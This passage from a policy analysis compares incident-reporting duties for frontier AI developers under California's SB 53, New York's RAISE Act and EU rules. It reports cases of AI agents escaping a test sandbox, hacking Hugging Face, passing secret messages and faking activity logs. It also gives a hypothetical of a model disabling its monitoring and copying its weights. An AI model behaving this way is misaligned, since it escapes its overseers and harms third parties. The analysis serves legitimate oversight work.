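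The 24-hour rule may not cover the committee's own example of a developer detecting that its model had helped someone develop a bioweapon. If nobody has released the weapon, there may be no death, injury or other harm yet. Unless the model also deceived its developer, the event then doesn't seem to fit any of the four definitions. The rule works better for harm already under way, such as a cyberattack on hospitals by a runaway model that has injured some patients and threatens more.

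The committee proposed the 24-hour rule in July 2025, when the theft of a model's weights was an incident in itself. The gap probably arose when legislators later added the injury requirement but kept the rule. A company that knew of an unreleased bioweapon would very likely call the police anyway, and other laws might require it to, but SB 53 apparently would not.

### Who else may receive a report

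Incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, but section 22757.13(e) lets Cal OES or the Attorney General send them to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. The statute says only that officials "may" share the reports, so a legislator can't use this provision to demand one. CalMatters, a California news outlet, nevertheless wrote in December 2025 that the state would share them with legislators and Newsom.

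Before sending a report on, officials must "strongly consider" risks related to trade secrets, public safety, national security and a developer's cybersecurity. They can still send a report if one of these risks exists. If a report described an unrepaired weakness in a developer's systems, Cal OES might choose not to send it to every member of the Legislature but still send it to a federal cybersecurity agency that could help. CalMatters expected that lawmakers might receive reports with some information redacted as trade secrets. SB 53 has no rules for redacting these copies, so officials would decide what to redact.

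SB 53 also does not expressly require recipients to keep a report confidential. The public-records exemption covers the report itself, so it should protect a copy held by another California agency.

The need-to-know rule for quarterly summaries applies to "any reports related to internal use", which could include an incident report about an unreleased model. The more specific permission to transmit incident reports would probably prevail, since otherwise Cal OES could tell lawmakers about incidents only if they involved released models.

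In the July 2025 version of the bill, developers would have sent incident reports directly to the Attorney General. That office enforces SB 53 and can seek penalties, so a company's lawyers might have been more guarded in what they wrote. Moving the reports to Cal OES may make companies more candid, but only slightly, because Cal OES can forward reports to appropriate state agencies, including the Attorney General.

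### What the annual summary can contain

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about critical safety incidents and send it to the Legislature and the Governor.

The summary covers only incidents that Cal OES has reviewed since the previous summary. The law sets no deadline for reviews, and either a slow review or the 15-day filing period can delay an incident to the next year's summary. A developer that discovered an incident on 22 December 2026 would have until 6 January 2027 to report it, five days after the first summary is due, so the incident might not appear in a summary until January 2028.

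Cal OES must leave out of its annual summary anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security, as well as anything that another federal or state law prohibits it from including. This is stricter than the rule for passing on individual reports, which only requires officials to consider similar risks. A lawmaker could therefore receive a full incident report containing a trade secret that the summary would have to omit.

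SB 53 does not list what the summary must include. Cal OES could use the four items on its form to publish the number of incidents of each kind, when they happened and how many involved internal use, or it could publish only a short, vague summary. The Assembly committee said the summary would not reveal which developer a report concerned, and CalMatters noted that it would not identify the models involved.

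Keeping companies anonymous in the annual summary will be difficult because there are so few frontier developers. Aggregation hides one report well among 500 others, but SB 53 may produce only a handful a year. If Cal OES disclosed that a model had deceived its developer during internal use in August, journalists might quickly guess the company. Cal OES could prevent this by giving less detail, but lawmakers would then learn little from the summary.

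### Whether the public can read it

SB 53 requires Cal OES to "produce" the summary report and "transmit" it, but doesn't expressly require the agency to post it online. The Assembly committee's September 2025 analysis says in one passage that Cal OES must "publish" the report, and calls the summaries public. This is weaker evidence of a posting requirement than it seems, because the sentence closely follows one in the July analysis, which said the Attorney General would publish a combined summary of incident and employee reports. By September, the bill had split that summary in two, and the committee's section-by-section description of that version says only that Cal OES must "submit" its report to the Legislature and the Governor.

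The public will probably still be able to request a copy of the annual summary, because the public-records exemption doesn't mention it.

A request for the summary may not be necessary. SB 53 tells Cal OES to send it under section 9795 of the Government Code, the general provision for agency reports to the Legislature. The California Assembly's *State and Local Agency Reports* (2026) records documents received under that section and directs readers to a public website, agencyreports.ca.gov. The summary's entry there, the Legislative Data Center's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, gives its first due date as 1 January 2027. The entry's spaces for a filing date, a title and a link were still blank in August 2026. The website should show whether Cal OES has filed the summary, but the agency may not supply a link to it.

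Cal OES's online *Reports to the Legislature* page lists several reports by the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, the unit whose page links to the SB 53 reporting portal. If Cal OES follows its usual practice, it will add the first summary to that list.

### How many reports arrived in 2026

As of early December 2026, no official appears to have said publicly how many critical safety incident reports Cal OES has received, although an Assembly committee held an oversight hearing on SB 53's results on 27 October. At the hearing, lawmakers questioned company executives and experts about cases in which developers had lost control of AI agents. *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026) reports that the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, promised a package of new bills once the Legislature returned.

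Three weeks later, the Governor of California announced recommendations that included expanding incident reporting. The announcement mentioned dozens of recent incidents, but this is not a count of reports to Cal OES, since many of the incidents may not have met SB 53's definition. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state considered the year's best-known case, an intrusion by OpenAI agents into the AI company Hugging Face, to fall outside that definition.

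The first summary could list few incidents or none, possibly because companies missed incidents or decided too readily that they didn't qualify. Before SB 53 took effect, Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher and a lead author of the state's expert report on frontier AI, told CalMatters that only three of the 13 companies his group had studied reported incidents regularly. A first summary with no incidents would be poor evidence that frontier models had caused no serious trouble in 2026, unless lawmakers also knew which events companies had considered and decided not to report.

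## The Hugging Face intrusion and California's reporting threshold

California's incident channel had its first public test about six months after SB 53 took effect. In June and July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for public use. Cal OES concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the intrusion.

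### How the public found out

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected the attack to its own testing. Hugging Face described more than 17,000 automated actions within a few hours, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that the agents behind the attack were its own (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on a more capable, unreleased model. A day earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that another unreleased model had left its isolated environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

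In August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI research group, published an investigation with more details. Pho reported their findings for the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The agents had left one another secret messages on a shared board, which about 1,200 of them found, and 700 joined the attack. The agents had also faked parts of their activity logs.

OpenAI gave the investigators access but limited what they could examine. They studied only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem.

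All of these disclosures were voluntary. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion or not disclosed it, the public might never have learned of it. OpenAI notified the EU AI Office and told Bloomberg that it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, but those contacts would not have informed the public.

### What Cal OES told legislators

On 10 August, the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee held a hearing on the intrusion. Jonathan Snow, deputy director for the Homeland Security Division of Cal OES, testified that it "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

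That is true, and a law that covered every such incident would be of little use. The state would learn nothing about the risks of a company's models from a report that criminals had stolen its payroll records, for example. But the attackers at Hugging Face were AI models, and the company testing them had lost control of them. SB 53 is supposed to give the state evidence about this kind of problem.

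The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said at the hearing that it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met SB 53's thresholds for an incident report when the law passed in 2025. She added that it was still unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

### The intrusion under each definition

In his reported remark, Snow doesn't say which part of the definition the intrusion failed to meet. His conclusion is easy to defend for three of the four kinds of critical safety incident.

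Unauthorized access to a model's weights meets California's reporting threshold only if it results in death or bodily injury. No published account mentions an injury or anyone taking OpenAI's weights.

Loss of control has the same injury requirement. OpenAI lost control of its agents, which left the test environment and attacked a company nobody had told them to attack. OpenAI would have had to report the incident if anyone had been injured as a result.

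Harm from a catastrophic risk is a slightly closer case. The agents' conduct matches two items on the statutory list, since they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But nothing reported about the intrusion comes near the required 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. In July it was unclear whether the agents had taken data belonging to Hugging Face's customers or partners. Even if they had, copying data is not obviously "property damage". Anyone arguing that the agents might have done far more harm would need to show how a break-in at Hugging Face could have led to a billion-dollar loss.

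### Whether the agents deceived OpenAI

Deceiving the developer is the only kind of incident that requires no harm, and Snow's conclusion about it is open to dispute. The agents faked parts of their activity logs, which a developer relies on to see what its models are doing, and communicated in secret while evading OpenAI's controls. That looks like using deceptive techniques to subvert a developer's controls or monitoring, although it would help to know whether the agents faked the logs to hide the attack or for some other reason.

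SB 53 excludes only tests designed to elicit the deception itself, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking. The exclusion is therefore narrower than KQED suggested when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI could argue that a realistic hacking test also invites deception, because hackers routinely cover their tracks. That argument would be stronger if the agents had altered only the simulated target's logs, and not records OpenAI used to supervise the test.

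The deception must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. The evidence that it did is that hundreds of agents coordinated an attack on a real company without human direction, and that some of them hid what they were doing. The evidence against is that the agents were apparently looking for the answers to their test, and that Hugging Face stopped them without help. Both positions are reasonable, and SB 53 does not specify how large an increase is material.

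When Snow testified, METR and Redwood had not yet published their findings. OpenAI staff had described the agents' message boards at a security conference in early August, but the fuller account of the deception came out later that month. Cal OES does not appear to have changed its position since.

Most public critics of the outcome accept that the law did not apply and criticize the law instead. The lawyers Arnold and Llerena treat the intrusion as a case where reporting was not mandatory and call for better information-sharing requirements. In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote at the end of November that no AI breakout had "clearly met that bar". They add that New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition, so the dispute over deception could recur in both states.

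Snow's reading does not bind a court. The Attorney General, who enforces SB 53, has since subpoenaed OpenAI over a series of incidents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

### What a report would have added

If the intrusion had been reportable and OpenAI had discovered it on 21 July, its report would have been due by 5 August. By then, OpenAI had already told the public which models were involved. SB 53 requires the Cal OES form to collect so little information that the confidential report could have contained less than OpenAI's public statement.

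A report about the irregular activity in May might have been much more useful, because it could have warned the state weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. But Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that it was an open question what OpenAI knew and when. In September, Reuters linked the company to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website.

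Other incidents show that companies may wait a month or more to report when they have no deadline. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, but took a month to tell the government and then emailed a general public inbox. The company later apologized and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Google waited nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. With a 15-day rule covering such events, Cal OES would have learned of them sooner. But SB 53 doesn't require a developer to notify the organization its model attacked, so the victims might have had to wait just as long.

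Because SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly, developers have no duty to report an event like the Hugging Face intrusion. They can still report it to Cal OES voluntarily, but the law's public-records exemption covers "a report of a critical safety incident" and may not apply to a report about an event outside that definition. Other exemptions might protect trade secrets or security details, but a cautious lawyer could still advise against filing.

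### Wiener's two answers

Scott Wiener, the author of SB 53, told KQED soon after OpenAI's disclosure that he still thought the law was strong. He said he had worked with Governor Newsom to produce a meaningful bill that Newsom would sign. He did not consider the work finished, because AI was changing so quickly.

By September Wiener, who was running for Congress, was more critical. He told Mission Local that SB 1047, the broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the intrusion because it had several ways to trigger state involvement. He didn't say which one he meant. SB 1047 would also have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Calvin argued that mandatory audits and further safety duties could have helped prevent such losses of control. This is possible, but an annual audit might easily miss a problem that developed during a few weeks of testing.

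Newsom's office answered that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Representative Ro Khanna, one of eight California members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, said he did not regret it, because he thought AI regulation should be federal.

The July 2025 draft of SB 53, with its broader definition of an incident, is a more useful comparison than SB 1047. The faked logs would have had a good chance of counting as deception under that draft, and any financial losses at Hugging Face might have made the loss of control reportable too. Legislators who want to cover similar events could start with wording they removed from the bill a year earlier.

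### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but on 21 August 2026 its global affairs team asked California to strengthen the law in a LinkedIn post. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as the first such request from a major AI laboratory.

The company wanted SB 53 to apply to frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents, which it described as behavior that "could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise the third party's confidential information". It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development, to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls.

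This wording is fairly broad because "could" might require a developer to watch for attacks that had not yet succeeded, but the "and" limits it to behavior that threatens both a third party's security controls and its confidential information. An agent that knocked a hospital's website offline without endangering private data would not seem to qualify. A model that evaded OpenAI's own controls but stayed inside the company would not seem to qualify either, although the separate cybersecurity request might help prevent such an evasion.

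OpenAI's request reportedly also emphasized monitoring more than reporting. A law could require a company to monitor its models closely without requiring it to tell Cal OES what it found. To close the gap exposed by the Hugging Face intrusion, legislators would have to add these events to the definition of a critical safety incident or create a separate duty to report them.

OpenAI said it wanted to "raise the safety and security bar across the industry". *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports an outside expert's view that the new rules could also protect OpenAI's lead by burdening competitors. OpenAI said that its stricter safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Smaller developers would find those costs harder to bear, but this is mainly an objection to the security requirements,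 because reporting a break-in costs much less than building the systems to prevent one.

### The executive order of 18 September

Newsom responded with *Executive Order N-9-26*. Its preamble cites individuals' apparent attempts to use AI to make biological weapons, and AI agents that had worked to hack other companies, "in some instances undetected for months". Kuang (2026) notes in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed two years before.

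An executive order can't change the definition in SB 53, so the governor's order directed the Government Operations Agency to consult Cal OES and national experts and send recommendations by 16 November on the feasibility and likely effectiveness of changing the law. One change to consider was a new definition of critical safety incidents that included "a range of loss-of-control incidents", which had to cover those that large frontier developers had recently reported. A definition that would not have covered the Hugging Face intrusion would therefore not meet the governor's request.

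The order also included a question about placing independent verification organizations inside large developers' laboratories to conduct periodic audits. Under SB 53, the developer alone first decides whether an event qualifies as a reportable incident, so an auditor who saw the logs could at least question a decision not to report.

On the day Newsom signed the order, the research organization GovAI published more detailed proposals in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The paper recommends mandatory reporting of near misses and of incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases, and rules on which data developers must preserve. To encourage early and candid reports, governments would try "safe harbor" arrangements, which protect a company from some legal consequences of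 what it reports. Under these proposals, OpenAI could not have decided for itself which weeks an investigation of a serious incident would cover.

### The November recommendations and the wait for a bill

The Government Operations Agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. In its announcement, the California governor's office summarized the recommendation on this subject as "expand safety incident reporting". The announcement did not include a new definition, a deadline or a list of reportable events.

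The same recommendation would require companies to develop verified protocols for containing and shutting down their models, and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Officials would need fast and fairly detailed reports to use this power, and SB 53's 15-day deadline would be far too slow. The power might also make companies more reluctant to report, since a report could lead to an order to shut down a valuable model.

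No bill to carry out the recommendations appears to have followed by early December 2026, partly because of timing. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) records that California's legislative session had ended by the governor's signing deadline of 30 September. The recommendations came out seven weeks after that deadline. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on outside audits of AI companies, urged Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers.

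Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when Newsom leaves office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Bauer-Kahan had already promised a package of bills for when the Legislature returned. Both promises leave open which incidents companies would have to report.

### How many reports a lower threshold would bring

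The table below applies three possible tests to events from 2026. The last column assumes that legislators simply remove the injury requirement for loss of control. OpenAI proposed its wording for monitoring, but the table treats it as a reporting rule. The two examples not described earlier, website hacking and form-filling, come from ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026).

| Event | SB 53 now | OpenAI's wording | Loss of control without injury |
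|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | No, according to Cal OES | Yes | Yes |
| An unreleased OpenAI model leaves its test environment and posts to GitHub | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |
| Agents that appear to be OpenAI's try and fail to hack a US Education Department website | Probably not | Arguable | Probably |
| An Anthropic model files 20 incomplete visa applications on a real government website | Probably not | No | Arguable |
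| Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sends a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website | Probably not | No | Arguable |

Some cases in the last column are arguable because SB 53 doesn't define loss of control. A model that fills in the wrong form has done something its developer didn't want, but so has a model that gives a wrong answer. In the Philadelphia case, if Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, Anthropic would have no duty to report the false tip under any of these tests.

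Minor events could be very numerous. Axios reported in September that tens of thousands of incidents were under review. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has described an "extensive and ongoing review" of how the company's agents used the internet during training and evaluation. Some of the findings were mild. For example, agents had read public information on the Securities and Exchange Commission's website in ways OpenAI hadn't expected.

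If companies had to file 20,000 reports a year, Cal OES would have to review about 55 a day, and a serious report could easily sit unread among thousands of trivial ones. The number of reports also depends on what counts as one incident. The attack on Hugging Face involved 700 agents and more than 17,000 actions, but it would make sense to cover it in a single report. Requiring a report for each agent's misbehavior would produce hundreds of nearly identical filings.

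The Carnegie report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues lists how to triage incident information among the early design choices that will shape California's approach for years. California could require a prompt individual report when a model gains unauthorized access to an outside system or deceives its developer, and only periodic totals for less serious events. Cal OES could then investigate a sudden rise in the totals without reading thousands of separate accounts. More reports would also make it easier to keep companies anonymous in a detailed annual summary.

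## New York's incident reports and its new oversight office

California would need a new statute to expand its incident reports, but New York may be able to do so by regulation. The RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. It also lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services (the DFS office) make rules that could require more filings than the statute does. An earlier version of the act would have given officials very different documents.

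### From the June bill to the final law

Both houses of New York's Legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025, according to Plural Policy's *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models* (2025). That version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. Each company had to write a "safety and security protocol" describing in detail how it tested its models and protected them from theft. It had to publish the protocol, which it could redact, and send the published copy to the Attorney General and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. If those officials asked, the company had to show them the protocol with only the redactions that federal law required.

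Officials could therefore have checked whether a redaction hid a real trade secret or an embarrassing gap in the company's testing. They had no similar right to see test results, which the company had to record and keep but did not have to hand over.

The June version also required developers to report a "safety incident" to both offices within 72 hours. The term covered the theft of a model's weights, the failure of important controls, and a model acting on its own without a user's request. The incident had to provide "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but nobody had to have been hurt. The Hugging Face intrusion would have been much more likely to qualify under this definition, although OpenAI could still have disputed that it increased the risk.

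The June version did not require quarterly summaries of internal-use risk, but it treated most internal use of a model as deployment. A company would therefore have needed a protocol before its staff used a new model for anything except developing or evaluating it.

City & State (2025) reported that Hochul opened negotiations with a proposal that copied California's SB 53 almost word for word, and that legislators won only a few changes to strengthen it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her memorandum on the RAISE Act, in which she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

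According to the law firm Davis Polk, Governor Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 on the condition that the Legislature formally pass the agreed changes. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) describes this kind of follow-up law, known in New York as a chapter amendment, as a way for the governor to sign bills that she might otherwise veto. Signing the bill did not change its wording, so it still gave the Attorney General the right to read a nearly unredacted protocol, even though Hochul and the sponsors had already agreed to replace that provision.

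The chapter amendment, S 8828, became law on 27 March 2026. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed and replaced the whole June text, and moved the effective date from the ninetieth day after signing to 1 January 2027. The ninetieth day was 19 March, so the June version, read literally, was in force for eight days. There is no sign that anyone filed or enforced anything under it.

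| | June 2025 version | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives private filings | Attorney General and homeland security division | DFS office |
| The company's safety plan | Redacted copy sent to both; nearly unredacted access on request | Published with redactions; no copy sent |
| Incidents | 72 hours; some reportable without any injury or damage | 72 hours; California's narrower definition |
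| Internal use | No regular summary | Summary every three months or on another agreed schedule |
| Freedom-of-information requests | No special exemption | Exemption for incident reports and, apparently, internal-use summaries |

Under the final law, officials lose access to the full safety plan and many early warnings, but they gain regular summaries about models that the public may not know exist. This could be a good exchange if the summaries are detailed. However, the June version specified what the safety plan had to describe, while the final law, like California's, specifies almost nothing about what a summary must contain.

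### What starts the 72-hour clock

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report critical safety incidents to the DFS office. New York defines these incidents as California does, and its reporting form must cover the same four items.

The deadline is stricter and more precise. A developer must report within 72 hours of "a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred" or of learning facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. Berman and Oberfield quote a description of the December agreement that mentions only the determination. The final text also includes reasonable belief, as the June version did.

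The statute doesn't specify which of the two deadlines applies if they differ, but the better reading is that the earlier one does. A developer could argue that meeting either one is enough, because legislators wrote "whichever occurs earlier" into the act's rule on renewing registrations but left those words out of the incident rule. This argument is weak because a company will nearly always have grounds for a reasonable belief before it makes a formal determination. If it could always wait for the determination, the reasonable-belief deadline would have almost no effect.

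Suppose a model is doing ordinary coding work for its developer in New York in early 2027:

- At 10 am on Monday 1 February, an engineer notices a gap in the model's activity logs. This could be a software fault, so it probably doesn't support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.
- At 4 pm on Tuesday 2 February, security staff find that the model deleted the entries. It was hiding that it had switched off its monitoring software and started copying its weights to an outside server.
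- At 3 pm on Monday 8 February, the company's safety committee concludes that this was a critical safety incident.

If Tuesday's findings establish a reasonable belief, the report is due by 4 pm on Friday 5 February, three days before the committee makes its determination. If the deadline runs only from that determination, the report is due by 3 pm on Thursday 11 February. In California, the developer would have until 17 February if it discovered the incident on the 2nd, or until 23 February if the committee's determination counted as the discovery.

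New York's rule makes it harder for a company to gain time by putting off a formal decision. The definition covers a model deceiving its developer only when this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, so the company could still argue that Tuesday's findings didn't yet show one. That would be difficult to argue if the model had been caught copying its own weights, but easier if it had only deleted a few log entries.

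A report filed after three days will often be incomplete. As in California, the developer may amend it later but doesn't have to. New York also has California's 24-hour rule for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### Summaries of internal-use risk

New York also requires large frontier developers to send the DFS office a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law requires only summaries, although *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) describes the filings as quarterly assessments. As in California, the word "any" leaves it unclear whether a company that makes no assessment has to file.

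New York differs most in its schedule. Developers must submit summaries every three months unless they request another reasonable schedule and the DFS office agrees to it. In California, a developer can set its own reasonable schedule and only has to inform the state. If a company that replaces its best internal model every two months asked to file every six months, the New York office could refuse and keep it on the three-month schedule.

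Some internal models could also fall outside New York's law entirely, because the RAISE Act applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. A model offered to customers in New York clearly qualifies. But if a company trained a model in Texas and only its California staff used it, it would have no duty to tell New York about the model. The case is less clear if a few employees in a Manhattan office use the model through servers elsewhere, because the act doesn't define "operating". *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) points out that SB 53 has no such limit.

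New York's limits on who may read a summary are somewhat looser than California's. The DFS office must take "all reasonable precautions" to restrict access to personnel authorized to know the information, whereas Cal OES must take all necessary precautions and restrict access to those with a specific need to know. The DFS office may also send both incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies. California's law expressly allows such sharing only for incident reports and employee reports.

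New York's office must also consider sending these documents to the Attorney General, who enforces the act. Before sharing one, it may weigh the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, but it doesn't have to. A developer's lawyers may therefore write a New York summary assuming a prosecutor will read it, even if this makes it less candid.

### Registration and fees

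The RAISE Act bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement with the DFS office and paid its share of the office's costs. SB 53 has no registration requirement.

The statement must give the company's identity, every name under which it does business, its principal address and the address of each of its New York offices. It must also name three people whom the office or other government bodies can contact with questions. In an emergency, these contacts could help New York officials reach the right person at a developer, but they wouldn't help a developer reach its model's victims. In the Australian case described by Fischer and Presta, OpenAI sent its warning to a general public inbox.

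A privately held developer must also list everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it, and former owners who held that much in the previous five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the developer must list only owners of 50 percent or more. A subsidiary of a listed company might therefore name only its parent, while a privately held rival of similar size would have to name many investors.

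Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model gets a new owner or the information changes materially. A funding round that gave a new investor 8 percent of a private company would probably count as a material change.

The statement must contain "all the information required by the office", so officials can add questions to the form. But the act gives the office no criteria for rejecting a complete statement, so filing is a form of registration, not a license to build or release a model.

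Large frontier developers pay for the whole system through "pro rata shares" of its direct and indirect costs. The act doesn't specify how to calculate the shares. If the office cost $8 million a year and eight companies registered, equal shares would be $1 million each, at most 0.2 percent of a large frontier developer's revenue. Shares based on revenue would put most of the cost on the biggest companies. Smaller frontier developers don't pay, although they must report incidents to the same office.

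### How rules could widen the filings

Section 1429 authorizes the DFS office to adopt rules to implement the act. If the office decides they would help safety and transparency, it "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements". The act's examples include information from after a critical safety incident, plans and protocols for sharing information, and sending frontier AI frameworks to the office.

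The first example could address incomplete early reports. A rule could require a developer to file a second report 30 days after an incident, explaining what caused it and what the company had changed. Neither New York's statute nor California's requires such a report.

A rule requiring developers to send the office their unredacted frameworks could restore some of what the June version offered. The office can already read the published frameworks online, so receiving the redacted versions directly would add little. The final law doesn't expressly allow the office to demand unredacted copies, but it doesn't forbid it. Developers would have the redacted passages available because they must keep them for five years.

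The extent of this power is uncertain. The office "may consider" additional requirements, and a developer could argue that this wording lets officials study new requirements but not adopt them. That reading would make the passage nearly pointless, since an agency generally doesn't need a law's permission to study something. The developer would have a better case against a rule that effectively rewrote the definition of a critical safety incident. If the office wanted reports of intrusions like the one at Hugging Face, it would be safer to create a separate report for near misses without changing the definition.

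The power also mainly concerns information. According to Spangler, Hochul said in September that the state could investigate safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". A rule requiring every developer to build one would be hard to justify as a reporting requirement, so it would probably need new legislation.

Cal OES has no comparable power to add new kinds of report. New York's office could respond to a new kind of incident within months, while California might have to wait for the next legislative session. New York's rules may also be easier to reverse under a governor who wants less oversight.

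### What the public can see

The only thing the act requires the DFS office to publish is a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements. The list must leave out the contact details, but the act doesn't expressly exclude owners or addresses, so the office could arguably publish those.

Even a list giving only the companies' names would add to what the public knows. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that neither the statute nor the state's announcement of the registration portal names any company the law covers. Once the list appears, outsiders will be able to see which companies accept that they are large frontier developers and ask why others are missing.

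From 1 January 2028, the office must also produce an annual report. Like California's summary, the report must include "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents officials have reviewed. It must also include any other information the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, any changes the office recommends to the act, and other relevant developments. The office could therefore describe what it has learned from internal-use summaries, perhaps by reporting that most companies had started giving models access to their training systems. The report must omit the same kinds of sensitive information as California's summary.

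The annual report goes to the governor and eight legislative leaders and committee members from both parties. The act doesn't expressly require the office to publish it, but no provision exempts it from New York's Freedom of Information Law, so the public should be able to request a copy. The first report is due a year after California's.

The RAISE Act exempts the incident reports themselves from New York's Freedom of Information Law. The exemption also covers copies that the DFS office sends to other government bodies, but a New York statute can't control how a federal agency or another state handles public-records requests.

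The exemption appears to contain a drafting mistake in its wording on internal-use summaries. It covers reports of internal-use assessments made "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one", but that section deals with the documents companies publish. The duty to file summaries is in section 1422. The mistake may have come from adapting California's law, which puts that duty in the same section as the public documents.

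A journalist could point to the incorrect section number in the act to argue that the summaries aren't exempt. A court would probably reject the argument, because the reference to internal-use assessments would otherwise protect nothing, and the act elsewhere requires a way to submit the summaries "confidentially". But some doubt remains, because New York courts tend to read exemptions from the Freedom of Information Law narrowly. The Legislature could remove that doubt by correcting the section number.

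The special exemption doesn't mention disclosure statements, so the public may be able to request the lists of owners, subject to the law's general exemptions for things such as trade secrets and personal privacy. Documents that the DFS office demands under new rules could also fall outside the special exemption. If the office required unredacted frameworks, developers would first want to know whether a competitor could obtain them.

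### How ready the office is

By early December 2026, New York had a registration portal and at least one full-time employee for the office, which it calls DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust). In September, Hochul had announced the office's first full-time hire, deputy director Marc Gilman. According to Spangler, Gilman is a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company.

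EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the portal opened on 10 November and that large frontier developers must register by 1 January. Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate enforcement unit a week after the portal opened and was still hiring for it.

The DFS office does not appear to have proposed any rules yet. Developers can comply without them, because the reporting duties are in the statute, but they will have to interpret "reasonable belief" and "operating" for themselves. The office also needs a working way to receive incident reports and confidential summaries. An incident on 1 January could require a report by 4 January, and the first internal-use summaries would probably arrive around the end of March.

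A proposal for a second RAISE Act was circulating before the first took effect. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that it would give regulators more authority to examine how companies develop models, require independent audits by state-licensed auditors and potentially limit the computing resources that AI companies use. The current act gives the DFS office no express power to demand a developer's full assessments, but under the proposal auditors could check whether the developer's summaries match them.

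## What model providers report to the EU AI Office

Providers of the most capable AI models must report more to the European Union than to California or New York, including some information before release. Some of these requirements come from the AI Act, which applies to every provider that places such a model on the EU market, and the rest come from the Code of Practice, which applies only to companies that chose to sign it.

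The EU amended the Act in 2026 through a package called the digital omnibus, which mainly postponed the requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) points out that the omnibus did not postpone the AI Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models, which began on 2 August 2026.

### Notifying the Commission

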